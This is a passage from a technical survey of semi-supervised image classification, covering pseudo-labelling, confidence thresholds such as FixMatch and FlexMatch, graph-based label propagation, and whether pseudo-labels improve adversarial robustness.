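Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Entropy regularisation, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed earlier, adds the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples to the training loss. Predictions have high entropy near the decision boundary, so training can reduce this term by moving the boundary to where few unlabelled examples lie. Pseudo-labels also push each prediction towards a single class, and Lee concluded that his method was equivalent to entropy regularisation, with α as the weight on the entropy term.

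Lee's measurements fit this account. With 600 labels, training on pseudo-labels lowered the average entropy from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test digits. Lower entropy shows only that the network became more certain, since a confident wrong answer also has low entropy. The drop in test error from 8.57% to 5.03% is the evidence that the boundary improved.

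Pseudo-labelling is only loosely equivalent to minimising entropy. If the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, the cross-entropy against the most probable class is −log(max *p*), the min-entropy. This is at most the entropy *H*(*p*), because *H*(*p*) is an average of −log *p* over the classes and −log(max *p*) is the smallest of those terms. Both are zero for a certain prediction, but their slopes differ greatly for uncertain ones. With two classes, where *p* is now the probability of the leading class, the slope with respect to the log-odds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) has size *p*(1 − *p*) log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for entropy and 1 − *p* for a pseudo-label.

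| Probability of the leading class | Push from entropy | Push from a pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

When a prediction is nearly tied between two classes, a pseudo-label pushes it about fifty times as hard as entropy minimisation does. In *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) trained networks to outline organs in medical scans, and they recommend minimising entropy directly. Early in training, many predictions are close to a tie. Minimising entropy barely changes them, so the true labels decide the outcome, whereas pseudo-labels drive them to one class or the other, and some of those errors are never undone.

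Entropy minimisation also lets the target change with the prediction, whereas pseudo-labelling holds it fixed during the update, as the formulas in *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020) show. Lee's method therefore needs rounding. If the fixed target were the network's own unrounded probabilities, it would already equal the prediction and the update would be zero.

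*Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) derives entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling from the same model. Suppose that *S* people label an image independently, each choosing class *c* with the network's probability $p_c$. The probability that they all agree is the sum of $p_c^S$ over the classes. Entropy minimisation maximises one lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, the negative entropy multiplied by *S* − 1, and pseudo-labelling maximises another, *S* log(max *p*).

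### Confirmation bias

A network trained on its own predictions also trains on its own mistakes. If it classifies a truck as a car with a probability of 0.6, the pseudo-label is "car", and training on that label makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, they found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

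Pseudo-labelling can do more harm than good. With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, their plain version had an error of 52.44%, compared with 43.64% for the same type of network trained on the labelled images alone. The two runs differ in some details, including stronger regularisation in the second, but pseudo-labels clearly gave no useful gain here. On the two crescents, with four labels each, the plain method drew a straight boundary across both.

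Arazo and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 and 0.3, which discourages fully confident predictions. The other was to include at least 16 labelled images in each batch. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 would otherwise contain one labelled image on average, and the pseudo-labels would outweigh it.

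| Version (CIFAR-10, 500 labels) | Error, % |
|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 |
| Mixup | 32.10 |
| Both | 13.68 |

With 4,000 labels, the plain version already had an error of only 11.40%, and both remedies together lowered it to 6.90%, so confirmation bias is mostly a problem of scarce labels. The remedies were also sensitive to the network's design. With 500 labels, the same recipe gave an error of 29.50% on another common architecture. Adding random colour changes and switching off a tenth of the units at random during training lowered that to 10.94%.

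### Confidence thresholds, and why they are not enough

One precaution is to use a pseudo-label only if the network gives it a high probability, for instance at least 0.95. Lee's 2013 paper has no such threshold, so every unlabelled image contributes to the loss as soon as α is above zero, although later papers often describe a threshold as part of his method.

A threshold does little on its own. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that pseudo-labelling with a threshold of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 had an error of 46.49% with 250 labels and 74.61% with 40. The table of pushes suggests that this is because the threshold keeps the images from which the network has the least left to learn. A prediction that passes has a probability of at least 0.95, so training on it pushes with a force of at most 0.05.

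FixMatch, the method of Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, gets around this by using two versions of each unlabelled image. The network first classifies a weakly altered copy, shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height and perhaps flipped left to right. If the top class has a probability of at least τ = 0.95, it becomes the pseudo-label. The network then has to predict that label for a strongly altered copy of the same image, with heavy random distortions and a square patch blanked out. The easy copy supplies a fairly reliable label and the hard copy leaves something to learn. For a batch of *N* unlabelled images *u*, the unlabelled loss is

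$$\ell_u=\frac1{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\max q_b\ge\tau\big]\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat q_b,\;p(\text{strong}(u_b))\big),\qquad q_b=p(\text{weak}(u_b)),$$

where *p* gives the network's probabilities, $\hat q_b$ is the most probable class in $q_b$, CE is the cross-entropy, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

FixMatch has no schedule like α(*t*). Sohn and colleagues found one unnecessary and suggest that the threshold has the same effect, because few predictions reach 0.95 early in training. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) notes that FixMatch strengthens this effect by dividing the unlabelled loss by the number of all unlabelled images in the batch, including those that failed the threshold. If 45 of 448 images pass, the unlabelled term has about a tenth of its full weight.

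With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error of 5.07%, compared with 49.78% for plain pseudo-labels in the same codebase. With 40 labels, four per class, its error was between 11% and 14%, depending on the type of distortion. With a single label per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% across runs. Accuracy depended heavily on which ten images were labelled, with a median of 78% for typical examples of each class and only 10%, the same as guessing, for outliers.

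Sohn and colleagues also tested variants of the method and found that it needs both weak and strong alteration. Training diverged early when strongly altered copies supplied the labels, and the network overfitted to its own predictions when unaltered images supplied them. When the network trained on weakly altered copies instead of strongly altered ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Low thresholds let more images through but reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so on this benchmark a smaller number of more accurate labels worked better.

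### A threshold for each class

A single threshold favours easy classes. Airplanes may reach 0.95 early while cats hardly ever do, and then the network trains on many airplanes and few cats and falls further behind on cats. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes that the network has learned less well. It can't measure accuracy per class without more labels, so Zhang and colleagues count how many unlabelled images the network currently assigns to class *c* with a probability above 0.95. Dividing this count by the count for the best class gives β(*c*), between 0 and 1, and the threshold for class *c* is

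$$\mathcal T(c)=\frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\cdot 0.95 .$$

If the leading class has 4,000 confident images and cats have 1,000, β is 0.25 and the threshold for cats is 0.14. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.1, so nearly every image the network labels a cat will count. Once cats reach 3,600 images, their threshold is 0.78. At the start, the network may assign most images to one arbitrary class. If the number of images not yet in use is larger than the leading class's count, it replaces that count as the divisor, so all the thresholds begin near zero and rise together.

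With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch cut FixMatch's error from 7.47% to 4.97%, and with 400 labels on CIFAR-100 it cut the error from 46.42% to 39.94%. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10 there was no gain (4.98% against FixMatch's 4.86%). FlexMatch also learned much faster, reaching 94.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200,000 updates, when FixMatch was at 56.35%. The FlexMatch paper's figure of 7.47% for FixMatch is far below the 11% to 14% that the original FixMatch paper reported for the same number of labels. This shows how much results with so few labels depend on the code and the choice of labelled images, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

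On the house-number digits of SVHN, FlexMatch raised the error from 3.81% to 8.19% with 40 labels and from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because some digits are much rarer than others. A rare digit never gets as many confident predictions as a common one, so its threshold stays low even after the network has learned it well, and wrong labels keep getting through. The number of confident predictions measures how well the network has learned a class only if the classes are about equally common in the unlabelled data.

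All these filters assume that a label with a high probability is likely to be right. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) reports that, compared with training only on the few labelled images, pseudo-label methods raise accuracy but worsen calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is correct.

### Unlabelled pools with the wrong images in them

Benchmarks usually make the unlabelled pool by removing labels from a clean dataset, so every image belongs to one of the known classes. A pool collected from the web will also contain images from other classes. A network trained on only ten classes has to spread its probability over those ten, and it may confidently label a photograph of a wolf as a dog.

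Earlier tests kept the unlabelled pool at a fixed size and replaced some known-class images with images from unseen classes. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that this also removes useful images, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing those images or from adding the others. They kept the known-class images fixed and only added unseen-class images. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, the network trained on labelled images alone reached 61.7% accuracy on the known classes. Four pseudo-label methods had the following accuracies.

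| Method | No unknown classes in the pool | All the unknown-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| FreeMatch (another method with adaptive thresholds) | 76.0% | 44.0% |

He et al. conclude that unknown classes do not necessarily harm these methods and sometimes help, as in a few cases they found, including one method that gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-10, FixMatch ended 25 points below the network that ignored the unlabelled pool. Most of the methods that held steady had gained little from the unlabelled images in the first place.

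The kind of foreign image matters too. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images, then added up to 50,000 images from elsewhere. Adding photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble CIFAR-10 but show other objects, lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 71.34% to 62.53% and FlexMatch's from 79.19% to 64.30%. The same number of house-number digits lowered FixMatch's accuracy by less than a point. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the network probably saw each CIFAR-10 image about half as often. This dilution can't explain FixMatch's loss, because the digits would have diluted the pool just as much. It may explain part of FlexMatch's, which lost 8 to 10 points even with digits and random noise.

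Near the end of training, foreign images from CIFAR-100 passed FixMatch's threshold only about 2% as often as genuine ones. Accuracy fell even though the threshold was excluding nearly all the foreign images by then, so more of the harm may occur earlier in training. Chen and colleagues also found a problem that accuracy did not reveal. With the digits in the pool, FixMatch's predictions became concentrated on a few classes, and their index of this concentration almost quadrupled. Their runs used about a twentieth of the usual number of updates, which is why even the clean baselines are low, and longer training might change the size of these effects.

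### Pre-trained networks, numerical targets and language models

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) points out that most of these methods were designed for networks that start from random weights. Large vision models trained on huge image collections start with good features, so their first pseudo-labels are much better. The paper proposes plain self-training with such models as a strong baseline. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses a large pre-trained model to label the images without any training on the task. The errors in those labels come from a different model, so the network in training is at least not repeating its own errors.

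Confidence thresholds don't work when the network predicts a number, such as a person's age from a photograph, because it gives no probability to compare with 0.95. *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches an uncertainty σ to each pseudo-label ŷ and uses the loss (ŷ − *f*)²/σ² + log σ², where *f* is the model's prediction. A large σ reduces the influence of a doubtful label, and the second term stops σ from growing without limit. A small extra network sets σ and learns to choose values that make the main model more accurate on labelled examples.

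For language models the pseudo-label is often a whole answer, and agreement between repeated attempts replaces confidence. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, had a model solve each unlabelled maths problem several times, with written reasoning. They kept only the problems whose final answers had low entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If four of five attempts agree, the score is 0.31. On four sets of problems, between 91% and 100% of the answers they kept were correct. They put these solutions into the model's prompt as worked examples instead of training on them. The gains were small, at 2 points on one set and 1 on another. The score fell slightly on the third set, and every method scored 100% on the fourth.

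In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers unlabelled questions many times, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label used to update its weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of these labels into two parts. One comes from taking a limited number of samples. They reduce its effect by making smaller updates where the vote looks unstable, which matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 settings. The other is that the model's most common answer may be wrong, and this generally can't be detected from the votes without outside supervision. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote of 5 samples about 68% of the time and a vote of 101 samples about 98% of the time.

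## Training a deep network on labels spread over a graph

Label propagation needs good features, which a deep network can learn, and a network that trains on its own pseudo-labels needs a way to correct its mistakes. *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Iscen, Tolias and colleagues, 2019) combines label propagation with deep learning. The method builds a graph from the network's features, propagates labels over the graph to produce pseudo-labels, and trains the network on them.

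### One round of the method

The network first trains on the labelled images alone, as in Lee's method, so that its features carry some information about the classes. Each round after that has six steps.

1. Run every image, labelled or not, through the network and record its feature vector $v_i$, the list of numbers that enters the final classification layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Link each image to its 50 nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is $\max(v_i\cdot v_j,0)^3$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.73 and a similarity of 0.5 gives only 0.125.
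3. Make the weights symmetric, normalise them to get the matrix *S* of Zhou and colleagues' method, and solve $(I-\alpha S)Z=Y$ with α = 0.99. Each row of *Z* holds one image's scores for all the classes.
4. Give each unlabelled image the class with the highest score in its row.
5. Compute a weight for each pseudo-label and a weight for each class.
6. Train the network for one epoch on all the images with these labels and weights, then return to step 1.

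Step 3 has a closed-form solution, but the inverse it requires is too large to be practical for 50,000 images. Conjugate gradient avoids computing the inverse by improving an approximate solution step by step. Each step only multiplies by the sparse matrix *S*, which has at most 5 million non-zero entries. Iscen and colleagues stop after at most 20 steps. Each step carries the labels one link further, so they travel at most about 20 links.

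The weight in step 5 for an individual pseudo-label measures its certainty. With $\hat z_i$ for image *i*'s scores rescaled to add up to 1, *H* for entropy and *c* for the number of classes,

$$\omega_i = 1-\frac{H(\hat z_i)}{\log c}.$$

An image with all its score on one class has weight 1, and an image with equal scores for every class has weight 0. An image whose score is split equally between two of ten classes still has a weight of 0.70, so the formula mainly reduces the weight of images about which the graph provides almost no information. Some wrong labels therefore keep a high weight. Most of the highest-weighted ones were trucks labelled as cars or birds labelled as frogs, with weights of about 0.8.

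The class weight $\zeta_j$ is one divided by the number of images that currently have class *j*. If 6,000 images have the label "frog" and 3,000 have the label "cat", each frog counts half as much as each cat. Without this weight, a class that spread too widely over the graph would also dominate training. The loss is

$$L=\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}}\zeta_{y_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\,\text{unlabelled}}\omega_i\,\zeta_{\hat y_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),\hat y_i),$$

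where ℓ is the cross-entropy, *f* the network, *y* a true label and *ŷ* a pseudo-label. On CIFAR-10, half of every batch of 100 images is labelled. With 500 labels, the network sees each labelled image about 99 times for every pass through the unlabelled ones.

### What each half contributes

Label propagation on its own is transductive, but here it runs only during training, to produce labels for the network. The trained network can classify a new image without the graph or the training images, so the method as a whole is inductive.

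The graph can also correct the network's mistakes. The final layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space, which it at first learns from the labelled images alone. Suppose an unusual photograph of a truck falls just on the car side of a boundary, and the network gives "car" a probability of 0.8 and "truck" 0.2. If most of the photograph's neighbours are trucks, and chains of similar images lead from them to a labelled truck, propagation will probably label it "truck". Training on the network's own label would push the prediction towards "car" with a force of 0.2, in the units used earlier for pseudo-labels. Training on the graph's label would push it towards "truck" with a force of 0.8, four times as strong.

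This works only if the features place the truck among other trucks. The same network computes the features, so if it has learned to represent trucks and cars similarly, the graph will connect trucks to cars.

Another way to use the graph is to penalise differences between neighbours' predictions in the loss. Iscen and colleagues point out that each update then influences only direct neighbours. Solving for *Z* first lets the network train towards the result of the whole spreading process.

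### Graph labels against network labels

Iscen and colleagues tested the effect of the label source by repeating the training with the network's own top class in place of the propagated one, keeping both weights. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each version misclassified. It also includes Mean Teacher, which trains a network to agree with a second copy of itself whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's.

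| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 49.08 | 40.03 | 29.58 | 21.63 |
| Network labels | 35.17 | 23.79 | 16.64 | 13.21 |
| Graph labels | 32.40 | 22.02 | 15.66 | 12.69 |
| Mean Teacher | 27.45 | 19.04 | 14.35 | 11.41 |
| Mean Teacher with graph labels | 24.02 | 16.93 | 13.22 | 10.61 |

Graph labels did better than network labels at every size, but their lead shrank from 2.8 points with 500 labels to 0.5 with 4,000. With 500 labels, the standard deviation across different choices of labelled images was 1.8 to 2.5 points. Most of the improvement over training on labelled images alone came from using pseudo-labels, whether from the graph or the network. Iscen and colleagues also checked both kinds against the true labels and found that graph labels were more accurate throughout training.

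The weights mattered at least as much as the source of the labels. With 500 labelled images, unweighted graph labels had an error of 36.53%, worse than weighted network labels. The class weight alone lowered this to 36.17%, the certainty weight alone to 33.32%, and both together to 32.40%. The propagation rule also mattered. A rule based on game theory had an error of 35.20% with both weights, no better than the network's own labels.

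Mean Teacher did better than graph labels alone, and adding graph labels to it helped at every number of labels tested, by 3.4 points with 500 labels and 0.8 with 4,000. Iscen and colleagues did not try Mean Teacher with network labels, so it's unclear how much of this gain depends on the graph.

Results on harder data were mixed. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of photographs at 84 × 84 pixels. The table gives error in percent, again with the number of labelled images.

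| Method | CIFAR-100, 4,000 | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | Mini-ImageNet, 4,000 | Mini-ImageNet, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.43 | 40.67 | 74.78 | 60.25 |
| Graph labels | 46.20 | 38.43 | 70.29 | 57.58 |
| Mean Teacher | 45.36 | 36.08 | 72.51 | 57.55 |
| Mean Teacher with graph labels | 43.73 | 35.92 | 72.78 | 57.35 |

With 4,000 labels on Mini-ImageNet, graph labels alone were best, and combining them with Mean Teacher removed the advantage. With 10,000 labels, the three methods were practically tied on top-one error, but Mean Teacher more often had the right class among its top five guesses, with a top-five error of 32.51% against 36.14% for graph labels.

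### Graphs on stronger features

In the first rounds, Iscen and colleagues' graph depends on a network trained on only a few hundred labelled images. Later work mostly takes its features from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a task that needs no labels, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph.

The quality of these features largely determines how many propagated labels are correct. *ReLaB* (Albert, Ortego and colleagues, 2020) tested five self-supervised methods on three network designs. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, between 17% and 78% of the propagated labels were wrong, depending on the combination. With the best method, a larger network reduced the error from 37% to 17%. On CIFAR-100, 45% of the propagated labels were wrong even with the best combination.

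To remove wrong labels, Albert and colleagues trained a network on all the propagated labels with a high learning rate, which discourages it from memorising wrong ones, and kept the images in each class with the lowest average loss. When they kept 50 images per class, 0.6% of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-100. They then gave the cleaned set to existing semi-supervised methods as if people had labelled it. With 40 true labels on CIFAR-10, this lowered the error of ReMixMatch, a forerunner of FixMatch, from 31.36% to 8.23%. With 250 labels, the error fell only from 7.80% to 6.71%. ReMixMatch on its own didn't have the self-supervised features, so the gain reflects better features as well as the graph.

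Their results also suggest that the propagation scores are a poor guide to which labels to trust. In a comparison with a different semi-supervised method, choosing images by their highest propagation score gave an error of 17.55%, compared with 12.38% when choosing them by the network's loss.

Propagation needs very few labels when the features are very strong. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation*, started from a large pre-trained vision network, trained it further on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and linked each image to its ten nearest neighbours. Labelling 50 of the 50,000 training images was enough for 97.0% accuracy on new images. Accuracy dropped substantially when they left the unlabelled training images out of the graph, so those images helped connect the labelled images to the new ones.

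Several papers build on such features. *Algebraic Multigrid Acceleration for Efficient Label Spreading* (2026) speeds up label spreading on graphs built from the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. *Integrating Large Language Models and Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Image Classification* (2026) uses a language model to revise the links between images. A graph neural network, which mixes each image's features with those of its neighbours, then assigns the labels. *Bounding Box Label Propagation for Re-Annotation of Document Layout Analysis Datasets* (2026) relabels the parts of scanned or digital documents using a graph that links each part to its 20 nearest neighbours.

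### Whether the graph still wins

When the features are good, labels from a graph still beat the network's own labels if very few images are labelled, but the lead is small when labels are more plentiful. *Progressive Representative Labeling for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the second case on ImageNet with 10% of the images labelled, about 128,000. The experiment kept the choice of unlabelled images fixed and changed only the method of labelling them. Final accuracy was 70.3% with the network's own labels, 70.8% with label propagation and 71.2% with a graph neural network. Retraining the graph neural network in stages, as its labelled set grew, raised accuracy to 72.1%.

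The choice of images made a larger difference than the switch to label propagation. Yan and colleagues favour images that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, because these lie in crowded regions and represent the dataset well. With labels from the network, choosing these images gave 70.3%, compared with 68.3% for the same number of images that passed a confidence threshold.

With very few labels, the clearest evidence comes from VAST, David and Weinshall's method. It uses a graph to compute class evidence for every image before training a classifier. Images with some class evidence pass it to their neighbours, and an image stops receiving once one class holds at least 75% of its evidence. VAST then trains a small classifier, using each image's shares of class evidence as soft labels. As a control, David and Weinshall used the same features, classifier and labelled images but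 took the soft labels from the classifier's own predictions. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy in percent, with fixed features from self-supervised learning.

| Method | 1 label per class | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 29.4 | 38.8 | 47.6 |
| Classifier's own labels | 30.4 | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| Iscen and colleagues' method | 37.4 | 44.9 | 51.1 |
| VAST | 39.2 | 47.8 | 54.4 |

Training on the classifier's own labels improved accuracy by about one point over training on labelled images alone, even though David and Weinshall chose the best confidence threshold for those labels. With one label per class, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 reduced accuracy from 30.4% to 10.9%. Training on the graph's labels gave higher accuracy than training on the classifier's own, but the difference shrank from 8.8 points to 6.2 as more labelled images were added. David and Weinshall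 expect confidence-based methods to perform comparably when more labels are available.

When the graph is poor, label propagation can do worse than training on the labelled images alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, only about 30% of the links between nearest neighbours joined images of the same class, compared with 56% on CIFAR-100. With four labels per class on Tiny ImageNet, Iscen and colleagues' method was 20.2% accurate, compared with 23.3% for training on the labelled images alone and 27.6% for VAST.

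Some propagation rules still perform poorly with strong features. With the features learned from 142 million outside images and one label per class on CIFAR-100, Iscen and colleagues' method scored 46.5%, below the harmonic method, which itself scored below copying the nearest label. Poisson learning scored 69.8% and VAST 70.1%. David and Weinshall ran their control, which used the classifier's own labels, on the weaker features, so the size of the graph's lead on features this strong is unknown.

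### Accuracy under attack

Iscen, Yan, Albert, Bai, David, Weinshall and their co-authors did not measure adversarial robustness, and their error rates all come from unaltered test images. Bai and colleagues did test robustness to random labelling mistakes, and their method reached 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the given labels were wrong. Random mistakes are scattered, so correct neighbours can outvote them, but an attacker could cluster them.

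Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a related method under attack in *GLL*. They replaced a network's final layers with label propagation, so each test image gets its class from a graph linking it to labelled training images. They worked out the exact gradients through the graph, which lets the whole network train with this layer in place. On CIFAR-10, under a repeated version of FGSM with a budget of 0.05, the graph layer reduced error from 91.79% to 45.59% with ordinary training and from 28.96% to 20.38% with adversarial training. Error on unaltered images rose by 0.7 points in both cases.

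These gains need a stronger test. The attack took five steps, each as large as the whole budget. The other two attacks were single-step FGSM and one that searches for a change with small Euclidean length. Brown and colleagues used neither MultiTargeted nor AutoAttack. A network that keeps more than half its accuracy without adversarial training may simply have a layer that is hard for such attacks to get through.

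The experiment also used true labels for every training image, so it tested a graph as a classifier and not as a source of pseudo-labels. Iscen and colleagues' method no longer uses the graph at test time, so it loses any protection that might come from comparing an attacker's altered image with its neighbours.

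## Whether better accuracy from pseudo-labels also means better robustness

Pseudo-labels alone can make a classifier more accurate, but they give it almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Carmon and colleagues showed this with a control experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the 50,000 labelled images, with no attacks during training, and it reached 96.0% standard accuracy. They then used this network to label 500,000 more images from 80 Million Tiny Images. A second network of the same design, trained on both sets and also without attacks, reached 96.4%. Repeated runs of such networks differ by about 0.1 points, so the gain is probably real. It is smaller than the gain from heavier image distortions during training, which take the same design to 97.4% without any extra images.

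A 20-step projected gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 cut the second network's accuracy to 0.3%, and a stronger version with 40 steps and five random starts cut it to 0%. Carmon and colleagues had tuned the stronger attack against a different, adversarially trained network, which if anything gave this one an advantage. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but an upper bound of 0% means that robust accuracy is 0%. The same images and pseudo-labels gave 62.5% robust accuracy when the second network was trained adversarially, so the extra images didn't cause the failure.

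Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lose nearly all their accuracy at this budget, so the experiment can't rule out that pseudo-labels slightly improve robustness. Detecting such a small effect would require testing with a smaller budget.

### What pseudo-labels leave unconstrained

Uesato and colleagues bound robust error by the sum of two terms, one for mistakes on unaltered inputs and one for answers that a permitted change can alter:

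$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f)\le \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]+\Pr\big[\text{there is a permitted } x' \text{ with } f(x')\neq f(x)\big].$$

For the self-trained network, the first term is 3.6%, so the second must be at least 96.4%. Ordinary training on pseudo-labels targets the first term, which was already small, and its loss does not include the second. Such a network also tends to imitate the network that labelled its data. When Uesato and colleagues varied the quality of the labelling network, the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on its labels fell by about 0.78 points for each extra point of label error.

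Pseudo-labels push the decision boundary out of crowded regions, but this does not necessarily put it far from every image. Real images help place the boundary only in the directions in which they differ from one another, and an attacker's changes are much smaller than those differences. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 pixel steps moves it a Euclidean distance of about 443 steps. Carmon and colleagues removed every Tiny Images picture within 2,000 steps of a test image to keep near-copies out of the training data, so none of their 500,000 unlabelled images lay within four times the distance an attacker could move a test image.

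A toy problem shows how a classifier can be perfect on the data and still easy to fool. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest are always 0. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Suppose the first weight is 1 and each of the others has size 0.05, left over from random initialization. Training never changes the other weights, because the update to each weight is proportional to its input, and those inputs are always 0.

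This classifier gets every example right, with a score of +1 or −1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can shift all 3,072 numbers against the signs of their weights. This changes the score by

$$0.0314\times(1+3{,}071\times 0.05)\approx 4.85,$$

so a score of +1 becomes −3.85. More unlabelled examples of the same kind would not help, however accurate their labels. If the unused weights were 0, the same attack would change the score by only 0.03. Real images do vary a little in almost every direction, so their effect on the weights isn't exactly zero, but the toy problem shows why accuracy on real images says little about the attacker's directions.

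Adding random noise to the training images covers directions in which the data never vary, but it isn't enough to make a network robust to adversarial inputs, because random noise rarely points in the direction that does the most damage. Stability training teaches a network to keep its predictions when random noise is added. Uesato and colleagues list an earlier CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with 94.64% standard accuracy and 0.15% accuracy under 20-step FGSM.

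### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training looks for that damaging direction without needing a label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, extended it and tested it more widely. For each image, labelled or not, the method finds the small change that most alters the network's current prediction, then trains the network to give the changed image its old prediction:

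$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big[p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta),\;p(\cdot\mid x+r,\hat\theta)\big],$$

$$L(\theta)=\ell_{\mathrm{labelled}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{x} D\big[p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta),\;p(\cdot\mid x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}},\theta)\big].$$

Here *p* gives the class probabilities, θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as fixed, and *N* is the number of images. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The prediction on the unchanged image acts as an unrounded pseudo-label. Without the change *r*, the two predictions would be equal and the network would have nothing to learn.

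The divergence is at its minimum at *r* = 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find *r*. Miyato and colleagues instead start with a tiny random change, calculate the gradient at that point and rescale it to length ε. This works because, for small changes, the divergence is approximately ½ *r*ᵀ*Hr*, where *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. Taking the gradient therefore multiplies the random change by *H*, which turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature.

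Under the same approximation, a random change has much less effect than the worst one. The worst change of length ε raises the divergence by ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of *H*. A random change of that length raises it on average by ½ε² times the mean of all the eigenvalues. If a CIFAR-10 network were sensitive in only one of its 3,072 input directions, a random change would on average have 1/3,072 of the effect of the worst one. Miyato and colleagues found that further gradient steps did not improve accuracy, and inferred that λ₁ was far larger than the next eigenvalue in their networks.

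The method worked well on ordinary accuracy. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same training with random changes. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, its error was 6.83%, compared with 8.41%.

Miyato and colleagues also tested robustness. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with the method and one without, made altered images from each, and tested both networks on both sets. When the changes were visible but didn't hide the object, the network trained with the method made far fewer mistakes on both sets. But they made the altered images with the same kind of attack used in training, and a more thorough search might have found changes that this attack missed.

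### Adapting it to robust training

Two groups then adapted virtual adversarial training to defend against per-pixel attacks. Uesato and colleagues replaced the search for *r* with a single FGSM step and compared this with a version that took ten steps of projected gradient descent. They used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10, and 1,000 and 60,000 for SVHN. Under a 20-step FGSM attack, the single-step version was 6.4 points less accurate than the ten-step version on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points less accurate on SVHN, but it still beat robust training on the labelled images alone by about 6 and 15 points. A loss that penalises changed predictions can therefore make use of unlabelled images, but it works better with a stronger attack.

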